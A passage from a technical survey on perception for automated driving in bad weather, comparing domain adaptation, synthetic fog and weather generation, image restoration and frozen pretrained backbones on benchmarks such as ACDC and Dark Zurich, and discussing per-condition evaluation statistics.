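A second drive along the same route in daylight costs much less than labels, and it shows where the road and the buildings are. GCMA and its successor MGCDA use such pairs together with twilight images, which are a smaller step from day than full night is. Sakaridis and colleagues describe MGCDA as follows:

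1. They train a daytime segmenter on Cityscapes.
2. An image-translation network redraws the Cityscapes images in the style of twilight and of night. The labels stay the same.
3. The daytime segmenter labels real daytime images from Dark Zurich.
4. A second segmenter trains on the artificial twilight images and on the real daytime images with their pseudo-labels.
5. This segmenter labels the real twilight images. Software finds the daytime image taken nearest to each one by GPS, shifts its predicted labels to the twilight camera's viewpoint and uses them to correct the pseudo-labels.
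6. A third segmenter trains on the artificial night images and on the real twilight images with the corrected labels. It is the final night model.

The final model therefore never trains on pseudo-labels for real night images, which would contain the most errors. The real night images only supply the style for the artificial ones.

Refign adds the paired views to teacher-student training by aligning the clear image with the adverse one and using the prediction from the clear image to correct the teacher's labels. In the results that Wang and colleagues list, adding Refign to DAFormer raised the ACDC score from 55.3% to 65.5%. As in labelling, the clear image helps most with things that don't move. The IoU rose from 45.8% to 95.7% for sky and from 56.9% to 89.5% for road, and these two classes account for over 4 of the 10 points gained. The IoU for people rose less, from 57.1% to 62.1%.

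### The share of the gap closed

A score of 48.7% after adaptation might be a large improvement for one network and a small one for another. A fairer measure compares the gain with what labels would have achieved on the same architecture:

share of gap closed = (adapted − source) / (oracle − source)

The source score comes from the network trained only on clear images, and the oracle score comes from the same network trained with labels from the target domain. A share of 0% means that adaptation left the score unchanged, and a negative share means that it lowered the score. The table applies the formula to ACDC's 2021 results.

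| Method | Network | Source | Adapted | Oracle | Share closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADVENT | DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 32.7 | 55.3 | −31% |
| CLAN | DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 55.3 | 6% |
| FDA | DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 45.7 | 55.3 | 45% |
| MGCDA | RefineNet | 43.7 | 48.7 | 65.3 | 23% |

MGCDA scores highest but closes only about half as much of its gap as FDA does, even though MGCDA also uses the paired clear images. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight unsupervised methods, and six did worse than no adaptation. These methods had achieved large gains in their usual test, adapting from computer-game images to Cityscapes, so results on that test did not predict results in bad weather well.

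The researchers also adapted DeepLabv2 to one condition at a time. For FDA, the results were:

| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| FDA | 39.5 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| Oracle | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Share closed | 32% | 46% | 67% | 40% |

FDA closes the smallest share in fog, as expected of a method that can't account for distance. Of the seven methods compared, only FDA improved on the source model in snow, where ADVENT lost 8 points.

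As with supervised training on ACDC, part of any improvement from adaptation comes from adjusting to Swiss roads and the camera rather than to the condition. GCMA's results suggest that this matters. Its target images, from Dark Zurich, contained no fog, but it scored 52.4% in ACDC's fog, compared with 46.4% for RefineNet trained on Cityscapes.

The share of the gap closed also depends on how well the researchers trained the source model. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* reports an adapted score of 49.5% on ACDC. If the oracle scored 55.3%, this result would close 66% of the gap from a source score of 38.0%, but 77% of the gap if the source model were poorly trained and scored only 30%.

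### Labelling 100 images instead

In 2021, labelling a few images worked better than any of the eight unsupervised methods. DeepLabv2 trained on 100 labelled ACDC images scored 47.1%, closing 53% of the gap. With 200 images it scored 49.3%, closing 65% of the gap. At 3.3 hours per image, labelling 100 images takes 330 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

The averages hide a large difference between classes, though. The table gives the IoU for DeepLabv2.

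| Class | Source | FDA | 100 labels | 1,600 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 71.9 | 73.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| Pavement | 26.2 | 34.7 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| Sky | 44.2 | 54.7 | 87.7 | 92.5 |
| Person | 43.1 | 47.0 | 42.5 | 51.1 |
| Rider | 22.1 | 28.5 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| Bus | 33.3 | 52.3 | 28.6 | 41.1 |

FDA beats the network trained on 100 labelled images in 11 of the 19 classes, including people, riders and every kind of vehicle except cars. The labels give a better average because they help so much with sky, pavement and buildings. Every image shows these, so 100 images contain plenty of examples, but few of the images contain a bus. FDA can still learn buses from the thousands of labelled Cityscapes images. The averages therefore don't show that 100 labels are better than adaptation for a developer who cares most about pedestrians. A developer could also use both.

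Wang and colleagues list two later adaptation methods that score just over 50% on ACDC with DeepLabv2, higher than the same network trained with 200 labels. But the supervised networks date from 2021, and current training methods might also improve the score with 200 labels.

### Scores since 2021

The table gives the ACDC test scores of later methods, all of which adapt from Cityscapes.

| Method | Year | mIoU |
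| --- | --- | --- |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 2022 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | 70.4 |
| Refign with HRDA | 2023 | 72.1 |
| CoDA | 2024 | 72.6 |
| WA2Net | 2025 | 73.8 |
| HeuSCM | 2026 | 72.9 |
| Ultra | 2026 | 73.0 |
| ICM | 2026 | 75.7 |

CoDA adapts in stages, from easier scenes to harder ones. HeuSCM, by Wang and colleagues, learns which classes to focus on at each point in training. *Ultra* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a segmenter together with a network that restores the image, and lets each influence the other only when doing so seems to help.

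The three best supervised networks in Leta and colleagues' comparison score 75.0%, 77.3% and 78.4%. Adaptation has therefore come close to supervised results, whereas in 2021 the best unsupervised method scored almost 30 points below the best supervised network.

Most of the progress came in 2022 and 2023, and the recent differences are too small to rank the methods. HeuSCM and Ultra are 0.1 points apart, and Ultra's two main components together added 0.6 points in its own tests with DAFormer. When Li and colleagues repeated their smaller experiments three times, the standard deviation between runs was usually 0.4 to 1.4 points.

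### How much comes from the network

The methods in the table also use better networks than the 2021 methods did. The most important part is the backbone, the pretrained layers that extract features from the image. DeepLabv2 has an older convolutional backbone, DAFormer and HRDA have a transformer, and ICM uses DINOv3, a model pretrained on a huge collection of web images.

Wang and colleagues ran HeuSCM on three architectures, which helps to separate the effect of the adaptation method from that of the architecture. HeuSCM scored 58.7% with DeepLabv2, 65.7% with DAFormer and 72.9% with HRDA. The HRDA score is 27 points higher than FDA's. About 13 of those points come from better adaptation on DeepLabv2, about 7 from the transformer and about 7 from HRDA's higher resolution.

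The 58.7% may exaggerate the progress in adaptation. HeuSCM builds on Refign and beats it by 10.7 points on the DeepLabv2 test scores, but by only 0.3 points on the validation images. With the other two architectures, its lead on the test images is less than a point. The 10.7-point difference may therefore come mainly from a weak Refign result.

Most of ICM's gain over MIC comes from its DINOv3 backbone. When Li and colleagues gave MIC the same backbone, ICM scored only 1.3 to 2.0 points higher. MIC with DINOv3 must therefore score about 74% on the test images, so the backbone accounts for 3 to 4 of the 5.3 points between MIC's published 70.4% and ICM's 75.7%. REIN and VLTSeg, which used no ACDC images, still score about 2 points higher than ICM.

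In the test of adaptation from computer-game images to Cityscapes, adaptation contributed more than the backbone. DACS, an earlier self-training method, scored 52.1% with its original network and 58.2% with DAFormer's transformer backbone. DAFormer's decoder and training strategies raised the score to 68.3%.

The 2026 papers compare adapted networks with each other and not with an oracle on the same backbone, so the share of the gap that these newer results close cannot generally be calculated. A supervised score from a different network cannot replace that oracle. The one exception is DeepLabv2, which has a matching oracle that scores 55.3%. HeuSCM scores 58.7% on that backbone and so closes 120% of the gap.

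The share can exceed 100% because the 2021 oracle isn't an upper limit. It was trained on 1,600 labelled ACDC images, while HeuSCM was trained on the labelled Cityscapes images, the unlabelled ACDC images and, through Refign, the paired clear views. HeuSCM also uses newer training methods. A fair oracle would be trained on the same images with the same methods, plus the ACDC labels.

*VFM-UDA++* (2025) makes such a comparison for ordinary weather. Its architecture scores 85.0% on Cityscapes when trained with Cityscapes labels, and 83.0% when trained instead on labels from several other real datasets. If the same held for fog and snow, a developer could use other people's labelled images and might need neither adaptation nor new labels. Testing this on ACDC would require labelled bad-weather images from elsewhere, which are scarce.

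### Night

Progress at night is harder to judge. On the 151 test images of Dark Zurich, ADVENT scored 29.7%, GCMA 42.0%, MGCDA 42.5%, DAFormer 53.8% and HRDA 55.9%. GCMA and MGCDA used the paired daytime images but scored lower than DAFormer and HRDA, which had better networks and didn't use those images. HRDA's results also vary between classes, from 90.5% for trains to 11.2% for buses, probably because so few images contain either.

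Newer methods report results on the 50 validation images instead. HeuSCM and Ultra both score 52.8% on those, while HRDA scores only 42.1%, 14 points below its score on the other set. Scores on the two sets therefore aren't directly comparable, and the newer methods' 52.8% doesn't mean that they are worse than HRDA. Dark Zurich has no labelled training images, so there is no oracle either.

Li and colleagues suspect that ICM is less effective on very dark scenes. Its gains on ACDC came mainly from fog and snow, and it did less well on ACDC's night images and on Dark Zurich. ICM copies patches that the teacher labels with high confidence over low-confidence patches of the same class, and trains the student to give the same labels as before. At night the teacher may confuse sky with trees, and ICM would then paste one over the other and reinforce the mistake. Across the full ACDC test set,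 ICM scores 77.4% for sky, while several methods with lower average scores across classes exceed 95%.

### Detectors and individual objects

Adapted detectors are further from practical use. Wang, Li and colleagues adapted detectors from clear BDD100K images to ACDC and measured mAP averaged over overlap thresholds. 2PCNet, a self-training method designed for day-to-night adaptation, scored 16.6% alone and 18.9% with Ultra. Instance-Warp scored 17.9% alone and 18.8% with Ultra. All four versions scored 8% or less on small objects, which include most distant pedestrians.

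At the more lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, the best of them scored 34.2%. The unadapted YOLO11m that Mahin and colleagues tested scored between 32% and 69% at that threshold, depending on the condition. Mahin and colleagues averaged over only four classes and used a different set of ACDC images, so this comparison doesn't show that adaptation made detectors worse. Without a source score and an oracle for the same detector, the share of the gap closed is unknown here too.

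In panoptic segmentation, which outlines each person and vehicle as well as labelling the background, much depends on how a method handles doubtful labels. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) starts from a network with a large pretrained backbone and measures panoptic quality (PQ), which combines the accuracy of the outlines with the share of objects found. Compared with the same network without adaptation, plain self-training lowered PQ by 5.5 points on ACDC but raised it by 7.3 on MUSES, another dataset of adverse conditions. The full method, which gives less weight to uncertain objects and leaves out uncertain pixels, raised PQ by 6.8 points on ACDC and 10.6 on MUSES.

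### Adapting during operation

All of these methods finish training before the car sets out. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the network during operation, using each new image. A common version changes only a few scaling numbers in each layer to make the network's predictions more confident. Other versions run both a teacher and a student network in the car. Nobody has to collect foggy images beforehand, because the network adapts to fog as the car drives through it.

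The network can drift, because its confident predictions may be wrong and the car has no labels to check them against. Suppose it labels a snow-covered pavement as road. The student learns this label, the teacher moves towards the student, and the teacher then gives the same label with more confidence. With α = 0.999 and one update per frame at 30 frames per second, the original weights make up only 37% of the teacher after 33 seconds. A few minutes on a snowy street could therefore replace most of the network that the developer tested.

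In ordinary UDA, every training step includes labelled source images, which counteract such errors, but plain self-training still lost 5.5 points in the *MC-PanDA++* test. A car may not have the source images on board. It also moves between conditions, so a network that has adapted to fog for ten minutes may perform worse when the fog ends.

Developers can limit drift by updating only a few weights, by restricting how much each weight can change, or by periodically restoring the original network. These measures also limit how much the network can adapt. Adaptation poses a further problem for safety-critical systems, because test results apply to the network the developer tested and not to the adapted version.

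The paired views also offer a safer option that leaves the network unchanged. Sakaridis and colleagues also tried MGCDA's map-guided correction at test time. A car could store daytime predictions for its route and use them to correct its output at night. This would help with roads and buildings but not pedestrians, and only where the car has a map.

### Why adaptation gives no guarantee

A result named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David sets out what adaptation can and can't promise. It applies to problems with two classes, such as sky and not sky. Let h be a model, ε_S(h) its error rate in the source domain and ε_T(h) its error rate in the target domain. Then

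ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the error on clear images, which a developer can measure with the source labels.

The second term measures how much the domains differ with respect to the family of models under consideration. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in that family, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. If two models disagree on 3% of the pixels by day and 40% at night, the term is at least 37 percentage points. Estimating it requires images from both domains but no labels. Adversarial alignment is meant to reduce this term.

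The last term is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family could achieve on both domains:

λ = min over h′ of [ ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) ]

The joint error term is small if one model could do well both by day and at night. Calculating it requires target labels, because it includes the model's errors in the target domain.

No method can avoid this problem by using the unlabelled images differently. For example, two cities could produce identical sets of night images in which 20% of the pixels are featureless black, with all of those pixels being sky in one city and buildings in the other. An adaptation method would receive the same data in both cases and produce the same network. That network would mislabel each black pixel in at least one of the cities, so in at least one city it would mislabel 10% or more of all pixels. If alignment has reduced the first two terms almost to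 zero, λ must be about 10% or more in that city, and the images cannot be used to tell which city it is.

Alignment can increase λ. If it makes the features of a dark sky identical to those of a daytime building, no model using those features can label both correctly. The second term then falls while the real error rises, which would fit ADVENT's results for sky.

The bound is an upper limit, so a network's error may be far below it. Adaptation often works because λ is small for much real weather, in which a car still looks more like a car than like anything else. But a developer can't confirm that λ is small for a new condition without labelling some images from it.

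In practice, researchers do use such labels. Li and colleagues chose ICM's settings using ACDC's 406 labelled validation images, which took about 1,340 hours to annotate. Without any target labels, a developer in 2021 could not have told whether adaptation had raised DeepLabv2's score to 45.7%, as FDA did, or lowered it to 32.7%, as ADVENT did.

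## Synthetic weather, image restoration and large pretrained models

Domain adaptation requires images of the target condition, although they don't need labels. A developer preparing a detector before the first snow has no such images. The developer can instead add artificial weather to clear images, clean up each bad-weather image before recognition, or start from a network already pretrained on a huge collection of images.

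### Fog from depth

Sakaridis and colleagues created Foggy Cityscapes by adding fog to the Cityscapes photographs. The Cityscapes car had two cameras side by side, and the shift between their views gives the distance to most points in the scene. The procedure is:

1. Software estimates the distance at each pixel and fills the gaps where it could not match the two views.
2. Software applies the fog equation to each pixel, with β set to 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 per metre, for visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m.
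3. The labels stay as they were.

*Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) gives the dataset's size as 2,975 training and 500 test images, the same as Cityscapes. The artificial fog is accurate only if the estimated distances are. At β = 0.02, a wall 50 m away should keep 37% of its contrast. If the software estimates the distance as 30 m, the wall keeps 55% and the fog in front of it looks too thin.

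Many later datasets use images from a single camera and estimate depth with a neural network. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that gives only relative depth, scaled from 0 to 1. Its β runs from 0.4 to 3.6 and has no unit, so it cannot be converted into metres of visibility or compared with the β of Foggy Cityscapes.

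Artificial fog also leaves more information in the image than real fog does. The dark car from the earlier example differs from the road by 60 brightness levels in clear air and by 8 at 100 m in fog. If the camera's noise is 2 levels, it is still at least 2 in real fog, so the contrast is at most four times the noise. In artificial fog, the equation shrinks the clear photograph's noise along with the contrast, to about 0.3 levels, and rounding to whole levels introduces a separate error of about 0.3. The contrast is then about 20 times the combined noise, and a network can learn to amplify it. Pouladi and colleagues cite a dataset called SynFog that simulates the whole imaging chain and reportedly prepares networks for real fog better than the equation alone does.

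### Generated rain, snow and night

Rain and snow are harder to add to images than fog because they change surfaces as well as the air. According to *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), pasting rain streaks onto drone images takes no account of the scene's geometry and lighting, and often leaves conspicuous streaks and colour shifts.

Generative networks learn the changes from real images instead. CycleGAN, for example, needs clear and rainy photographs, but they don't have to show the same scenes. It trains one network to make clear images rainy and another to reverse the change, and penalises them if an image converted and then converted back differs from the original. Such networks can produce road reflections and the glow around headlights. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes a comparison on BDD100K in which detectors trained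 on style-transfer images performed best in real bad weather, ahead of those trained on images from hand-written effects or CycleGAN-type networks.

Night scenes remain difficult to generate. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) compares generated images with real ones from ACDC. In most weather, the generated images were closer to the real ones than images from older synthetic datasets were, but at night an older dataset was closer.

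The newest generators are driving world models, networks pretrained to produce realistic driving video. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, adapted one so that it changes the weather in a recorded video. They had no matching pairs of clear and bad-weather videos, so they made their own:

1. They took 7,000 real videos of fog, rain and snow. An image editor turned the first frame of each into a clear one, and a world model extended the clear look to the other frames.
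2. They trained their own model to turn these artificial clear videos back into the real bad-weather ones. The weather it learned to produce was therefore real.
3. They used the model to add weather to 1,000 real clear videos, and trained it to undo the change.
4. The model could now make better clear versions of the 7,000 bad-weather videos, and these replaced the first set in further training.
5. Finally, they rewarded the model for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles where they were.

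The last step raised the average overlap of these objects between input and output from 0.54 to 0.69. The old labels are useful only if the objects stay in place, and 0.69 would still fall short of the 0.7 threshold for runway boxes. Some of the mismatch comes from the segmenter that measures the overlap, since it also detects less in bad weather. Ning and colleagues scored their videos for realism and structure, but those scores don't show whether training on the videos improves a detector.

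*FrozenDrive* (2026) trained driving models partly on generated scenes, then tested them on 12 real night scenes and 12 real rain scenes from the nuScenes dataset. At night, its data gave the best overall results of the methods compared, with more accurate 3D detection and smaller planning errors. But each scene lasts 20 seconds, so the night test covers four minutes of driving. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also reports better perception with generated video, especially in rare situations, but the method takes a lot of time and computing.

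Gains are often larger in tests on generated images. *HG-Lane* (2026) generated images of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk for lane detection, and reports that one detector's F1 score rose by 38.8% in snow and 26.8% in fog on its own benchmark. The score also rose by 8.6% on normal images, so part of the gain is unrelated to weather. *WILD SAM* (2026) found that synthetic data alone sometimes slightly lowered the accuracy of lidar detectors, and that the largest gain came from combining it with the method's other augmented frames.

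These generators also still need real recordings of bad weather. *RealWeather* relies on 7,000 recorded videos. *AutoAWG* (2026) trained its generator on nuScenes and on short videos made from ACDC's 4,006 adverse images, which include the test images, so a detector trained on its output would have an unfair advantage on ACDC.

### Cleaning the image before recognition

Restoration networks remove fog, rain or darkness from an image and pass the result to an ordinary detector. The detector needs no retraining, and the restored image usually looks much better to a person.

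The restored image contains no more information than the foggy one. Removing fog means subtracting the veil and dividing by t, the share of light that got through. For the car at 100 m, t is 14%, so the division restores the contrast from 8 to 60 levels but also raises the noise from 2 to about 15. A restoration network can smooth the noise away, but it may also smooth away a distant pedestrian or fill in plausible detail that was never there. Most such networks learn to match the clear image pixel by pixel, so losing a pedestrian who covers 50 pixels barely changes the training score.

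*Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) tested two restoration networks, each placed in front of the detector YOLOv10. In synthetic haze, they raised its mAP from 50.5% to 77.9% and 79.9%. On RTTS, a set of real hazy photographs, they raised it from 42.6% to only 45.5% and 46.1%. Testing only on synthetic haze would have overestimated the real gain by a factor of about nine.

Restoration also takes time. On a small on-board computer, Leta and colleagues ran the segmenter BiSeNetV2 at 94 frames per second. Putting the restoration network DehazeFormer in front of it cut the rate to 54. A larger network, Restormer, cut it to 18, which is too slow for a camera that takes 30 frames per second. In dense synthetic fog, the segmenter scored 54.2% alone, 71.5% with DehazeFormer and 72.3% with Restormer.

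Whether restoration helps depends on what the detector was trained on. Pouladi and colleagues trained versions of the detector YOLO11 to find drones in the sky, then tracked drones in clear, foggy and restored videos. The table shows one version's results on one video. The score is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false boxes and identity mix-ups) to drones to be found, so 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Clear video | Heavy fog | Heavy fog, restored |
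| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All clear | 0.995 | 0.140 | 0.485 |
| Half foggy | 0.990 | 0.540 | 0.360 |
| All foggy | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.645 |

Restoration helped the detector trained on clear images and harmed the two trained with fog, probably because restored images resemble neither kind of training image. This pattern did not hold for every video and detector, but training with fog was more reliable overall than restoration. In one case, restoration lowered the score of a detector trained on clear images from 0 to −0.58. The detector had found nothing in the fog, but drew many boxes in the wrong places after restoration.

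*Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) reports a similar result for ground objects seen from drones. The choice of restoration method noticeably affected a detector trained on clear images, but had much less effect on one trained on restored images.

### LiDSeg in synthetic and real fog

Leta and colleagues use restoration only during training. Their method, LiDSeg, adds a small guidance branch to a fast segmenter. During training on Foggy Cityscapes, a decoder has to rebuild the clear image from the branch's features, so the branch learns to keep what fog obscures. The decoder isn't needed after training, but the branch still feeds its features into the segmenter, with learned weights that set how much each feature counts. With BiSeNetV2 as the segmenter, LiDSeg runs at 83 frames per second.

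The table compares the mIoU of four segmenters with and without the guidance branch. Dense fog means synthetic fog with 150 m visibility. Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving contain real fog, and LiDSeg used neither for training.

| Network | Clear | Dense fog | Foggy Zurich | Foggy Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 41.0 |
| BiSeNetV2, guided | 76.7 | 74.2 | 53.5 | 50.4 |
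| DDRNet | 77.8 | 56.1 | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| DDRNet, guided | 76.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| STDC | 71.8 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| STDC, guided | 76.9 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| PIDNet | 74.0 | 58.9 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| PIDNet, guided | 76.8 | 74.2 | 52.6 | 50.8 |

Results on synthetic fog understate how much real fog affects the guided networks. These networks lose only 2.5 to 2.8 points between clear air and dense synthetic fog, while the unguided ones lose 15 to 22. On real fog, the guided networks score between 50% and 54%, more than 20 points lower than on synthetic fog.

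As on ACDC, part of that gap comes from differences in cameras and places, and the unguided networks also lose 13 to 19 points between dense synthetic fog and real fog. But the synthetic test was also easier than real driving, because LiDSeg trained on three fog densities, all made with one equation, and was tested on the same three. Synthetic fog also preserves faint contrast that camera noise would hide in real fog, and a branch trained to rebuild clear images could readily exploit that contrast.

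The improvement carries over in part to real fog. Guidance adds 15 to 20 points in dense synthetic fog, 13 to 15 on Foggy Zurich and 8 to 10 on Foggy Driving. LiDSeg also beat the older methods in the comparison, several of which had trained on unlabelled images from Foggy Zurich. The synthetic test therefore correctly showed that the method helps, but did not accurately predict how well the network would perform in real fog. Leaving one fog density out of training, or testing on fog from a different simulator, would have made the test harder with little extra work.

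To check that the gain didn't come from size alone, Leta and colleagues enlarged two of the networks and trained them on the same fog without guidance. The enlarged networks scored 56.9% and 57.8% in dense fog, at most 2.7 points above the originals. This is puzzling because training on fog helps far more elsewhere.

LiDSeg scored 75.1% on ACDC after training on ACDC's labels, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar weather. The synthetic training still helped. On the ACDC validation set, BiSeNetV2 scored 73.6% when it had learned to rebuild clear images and 67.0% when it had not.

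### Frozen features from large pretrained models

Domain generalisation means training a model to work in conditions for which the developer has no images. The most successful methods start with a large backbone such as DINOv2, which was trained on about 142 million unlabelled images. Training all of its 300 million or more parameters on 2,975 Cityscapes images could overwrite what it learned about other kinds of scene. REIN therefore freezes the backbone and trains small additions between its layers.

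Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, describe how this works. A frozen layer L turns the features f of each small patch of the image into new features. REIN adds a correction Δf before the next layer:

f_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(f_i + Δf_i)

To calculate the correction, REIN compares the patch with a set of learned vectors, called tokens, and mixes them according to how well each one matches, so patches of road and patches of bicycle get different corrections. One token takes part in the comparison but adds nothing, so a patch whose features are already suitable can match that token and stay almost unchanged. Training adjusts a small network that all layers share, the tokens, and the final part that assigns the labels. The additions have less than 1% as many parameters as the backbone.

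Wei and colleagues froze a DINOv2 backbone, trained only the final part of the network on images from a computer game, and tested it on three real street datasets. It averaged 65.5%, compared with 55.9% for HRDA. With the largest DINOv2 model, adding an improved REIN beat retraining the whole network by 2.4 to 6.4 points in three tests.

Later methods change how the additions work. *SoMA* (2024) splits each weight matrix into components and trains only the least important ones. On a similar test from synthetic to real streets, it averages 68.3% with DINOv2 and 45.5% with ResNet-101, an older and smaller network. The backbone therefore affects the score far more than the fine-tuning method does. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) combines DINOv2 with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and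 filters out feature patterns that vary with the look of a scene. Trained on one real street dataset, its network scores 67.6% on BDD100K and 78.5% on Mapillary Vistas.

The ACDC scores are comparable only if the training data are stated:

| Method | Labelled training images | ACDC images used | ACDC mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | none | 35.3 |
| REIN | Cityscapes | none | 77.6 |
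| VLTSeg | Cityscapes | none | 77.9 |
| ICM | Cityscapes | unlabelled | 75.7 |
| LiDSeg with PIDNet | Foggy Cityscapes, ACDC | labelled | 75.1 |
| CLIPSelf | Cityscapes, 7 classes only | none | 42.6 |

*Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) reports CLIPSelf's result on a harder task, in which the network has labels for seven of the 19 classes and must recognise the other 12 from their names. The improved REIN of Wei and colleagues, trained on Cityscapes, averages 71.7% over ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. That average can't be compared with the scores for ACDC alone.

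REIN and VLTSeg are the strongest evidence that a developer can do without images of the target condition. The pretraining data probably still included bad weather, because a collection of 142 million pictures is bound to contain rain, snow and night. Wei and colleagues consider such conditions underrepresented in that data, which may be one reason REIN still loses about 20 points at night. The car also has to run the whole frozen backbone, however few parameters the developer trained.

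### The price in clear weather

Training on foggy images can make a detector worse on a clear day. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* measures this effect for a ground camera used to detect drones. It compares a detector trained on clear images with one trained on a mixture in which half the images have synthetic fog. The table gives mAP averaged over overlap thresholds. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the time fog of that density would have to be present for the mixed training to improve mAP on average.

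| Fog level | Clear training | Mixed training | Break-even share of fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 | – |
| Lightest | 37.3 | 49.6 | 30% |
| Third | 18.8 | 46.3 | 16% |
| Fifth | 8.8 | 40.8 | 14% |
| Heaviest | 2.2 | 9.3 | 42% |

Mixed training lowers the clear-weather score by 5.2 points, or 9.1%. It helps most in moderate fog and can't prevent the collapse in the heaviest fog, where the drone has little contrast left. At an airfield with fog on 5% of days, the mixed detector would have the lower average score. It could still be the right choice if missing a drone in fog is much worse than making a few extra errors in clear weather.

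The break-even shares are rough because the simulation has no real distances and makes the fog thickest in the middle of the image, where most of the drones are. With evenly spread fog, the detector trained on clear images scored 49.2% at the lightest fog level instead of 37.3%, so mixed training would have much less to gain in light fog.

Training on artificial weather also doesn't always reduce performance in clear weather. Pouladi and colleagues tested three sizes of detector on four clear videos. With one of their two trackers, replacing half of the training images with foggy versions lowered the tracking score in only one of the 12 cases, by 0.005, and raised it in eight. Replacing all of them lowered it in four. Their videos came from a different dataset than the training images, so the fog may have helped by preparing the detectors for unfamiliar images in general. In the other study,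 the training and test videos came from the same dataset, which favored a detector trained only on its clear images. Three of LiDSeg's four networks improved in clear weather, while DDRNet lost 0.9 points. The loss can also appear in another adverse condition, as with Pettersen and Zhu's racing detector, which got slightly worse in snow after training on artificial weather.

Restoration can also make detection worse in clear weather if it runs all the time, because it can add artefacts to images that had nothing wrong with them. Pouladi and colleagues suggest choosing the detector, or switching restoration on and off, according to the estimated visibility. Such a system could keep the detector trained on clear images for clear days, provided it can estimate how thick the fog is.

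## Testing each condition separately

Whether training on fog is worthwhile depends on how often fog occurs, and so does any score that averages over conditions. For example, a test for a pedestrian detector might contain 10,000 pedestrians, 95% of them in clear daylight and 5% in fog at night.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
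| Fog at night | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.95% | 195 |

The total miss rate would meet a limit of 2%, although the detector misses one in five people on foggy nights. The total can also improve while detection in the dangerous condition gets worse. If the next version misses 0.5% of people in clear daylight and 25% in night fog, its total miss rate falls to 1.7%.

### Weighting by exposure

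A test set rarely has the same mix of conditions as the roads where the system will drive. An evaluator can correct for this by scoring each stratum (the test cases from one condition) separately and weighting the results:

total miss rate = Σ wᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the miss rate in condition i, and wᵢ is the share of pedestrians whom the car will meet in that condition.

The weights have to be shares of the pedestrians encountered, not of driving hours. If night fog accounts for 5% of driving hours but the car meets only a fifth as many pedestrians per hour in it, the right weight is about 1%. The weighted miss rate is then only 1.2%, but the detector still misses one in five pedestrians in night fog. A developer therefore needs a limit for each stratum as well as for the weighted total. If the detector fails in one stratum, the developer can improve the detector or exclude that condition from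 the operational design domain (ODD).

Weighting also can't correct the mix within a stratum. If the fog in the test was thinner than the fog on the road, the 20% is itself too low.

### Why ACDC's total is not the mean of its conditions

An mIoU can't be weighted in the same way. For DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes, the mean of the scores on the four ACDC conditions is 40.7%, but the score on all the test images together is 41.6%. For Leta and colleagues' largest model, the two figures are 73.6% and 75.1%.

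The pooled score differs from the mean of the separate scores because it adds up the pixels from all conditions before dividing. Suppose a segmenter's correct, wrong and missed truck pixels add up to 100,000 by day, of which 66,000 are correct, and to 10,000 at night, of which 800 are correct. Its IoU for trucks is 66% by day and 8% at night, with a mean of 37%. The pooled IoU is 66,800 / 110,000, or 61%, because only 10,000 of the 110,000 pixels come from the night images.

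To estimate the mIoU for the mix of conditions met in service, an evaluator has to weight each condition's pixel counts before calculating the IoU. Average precision has a similar problem. Pooled average precision ranks the boxes from all conditions in one list, so it also depends on whether a confidence of 0.6 is as reliable in fog as in sunshine.

### How many cases each condition needs

Scores for conditions with few test examples are very uncertain. If a test set has 50 pedestrians in night fog and the detector misses 10 of them, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 34%.

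The smallest test that can establish a low miss rate is one without any misses. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. This must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If a detector goes through 299 cases without a miss, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. Far fewer cases will usually reveal a serious weakness, since a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians has less than a 5% chance of going through 14 cases without a miss.

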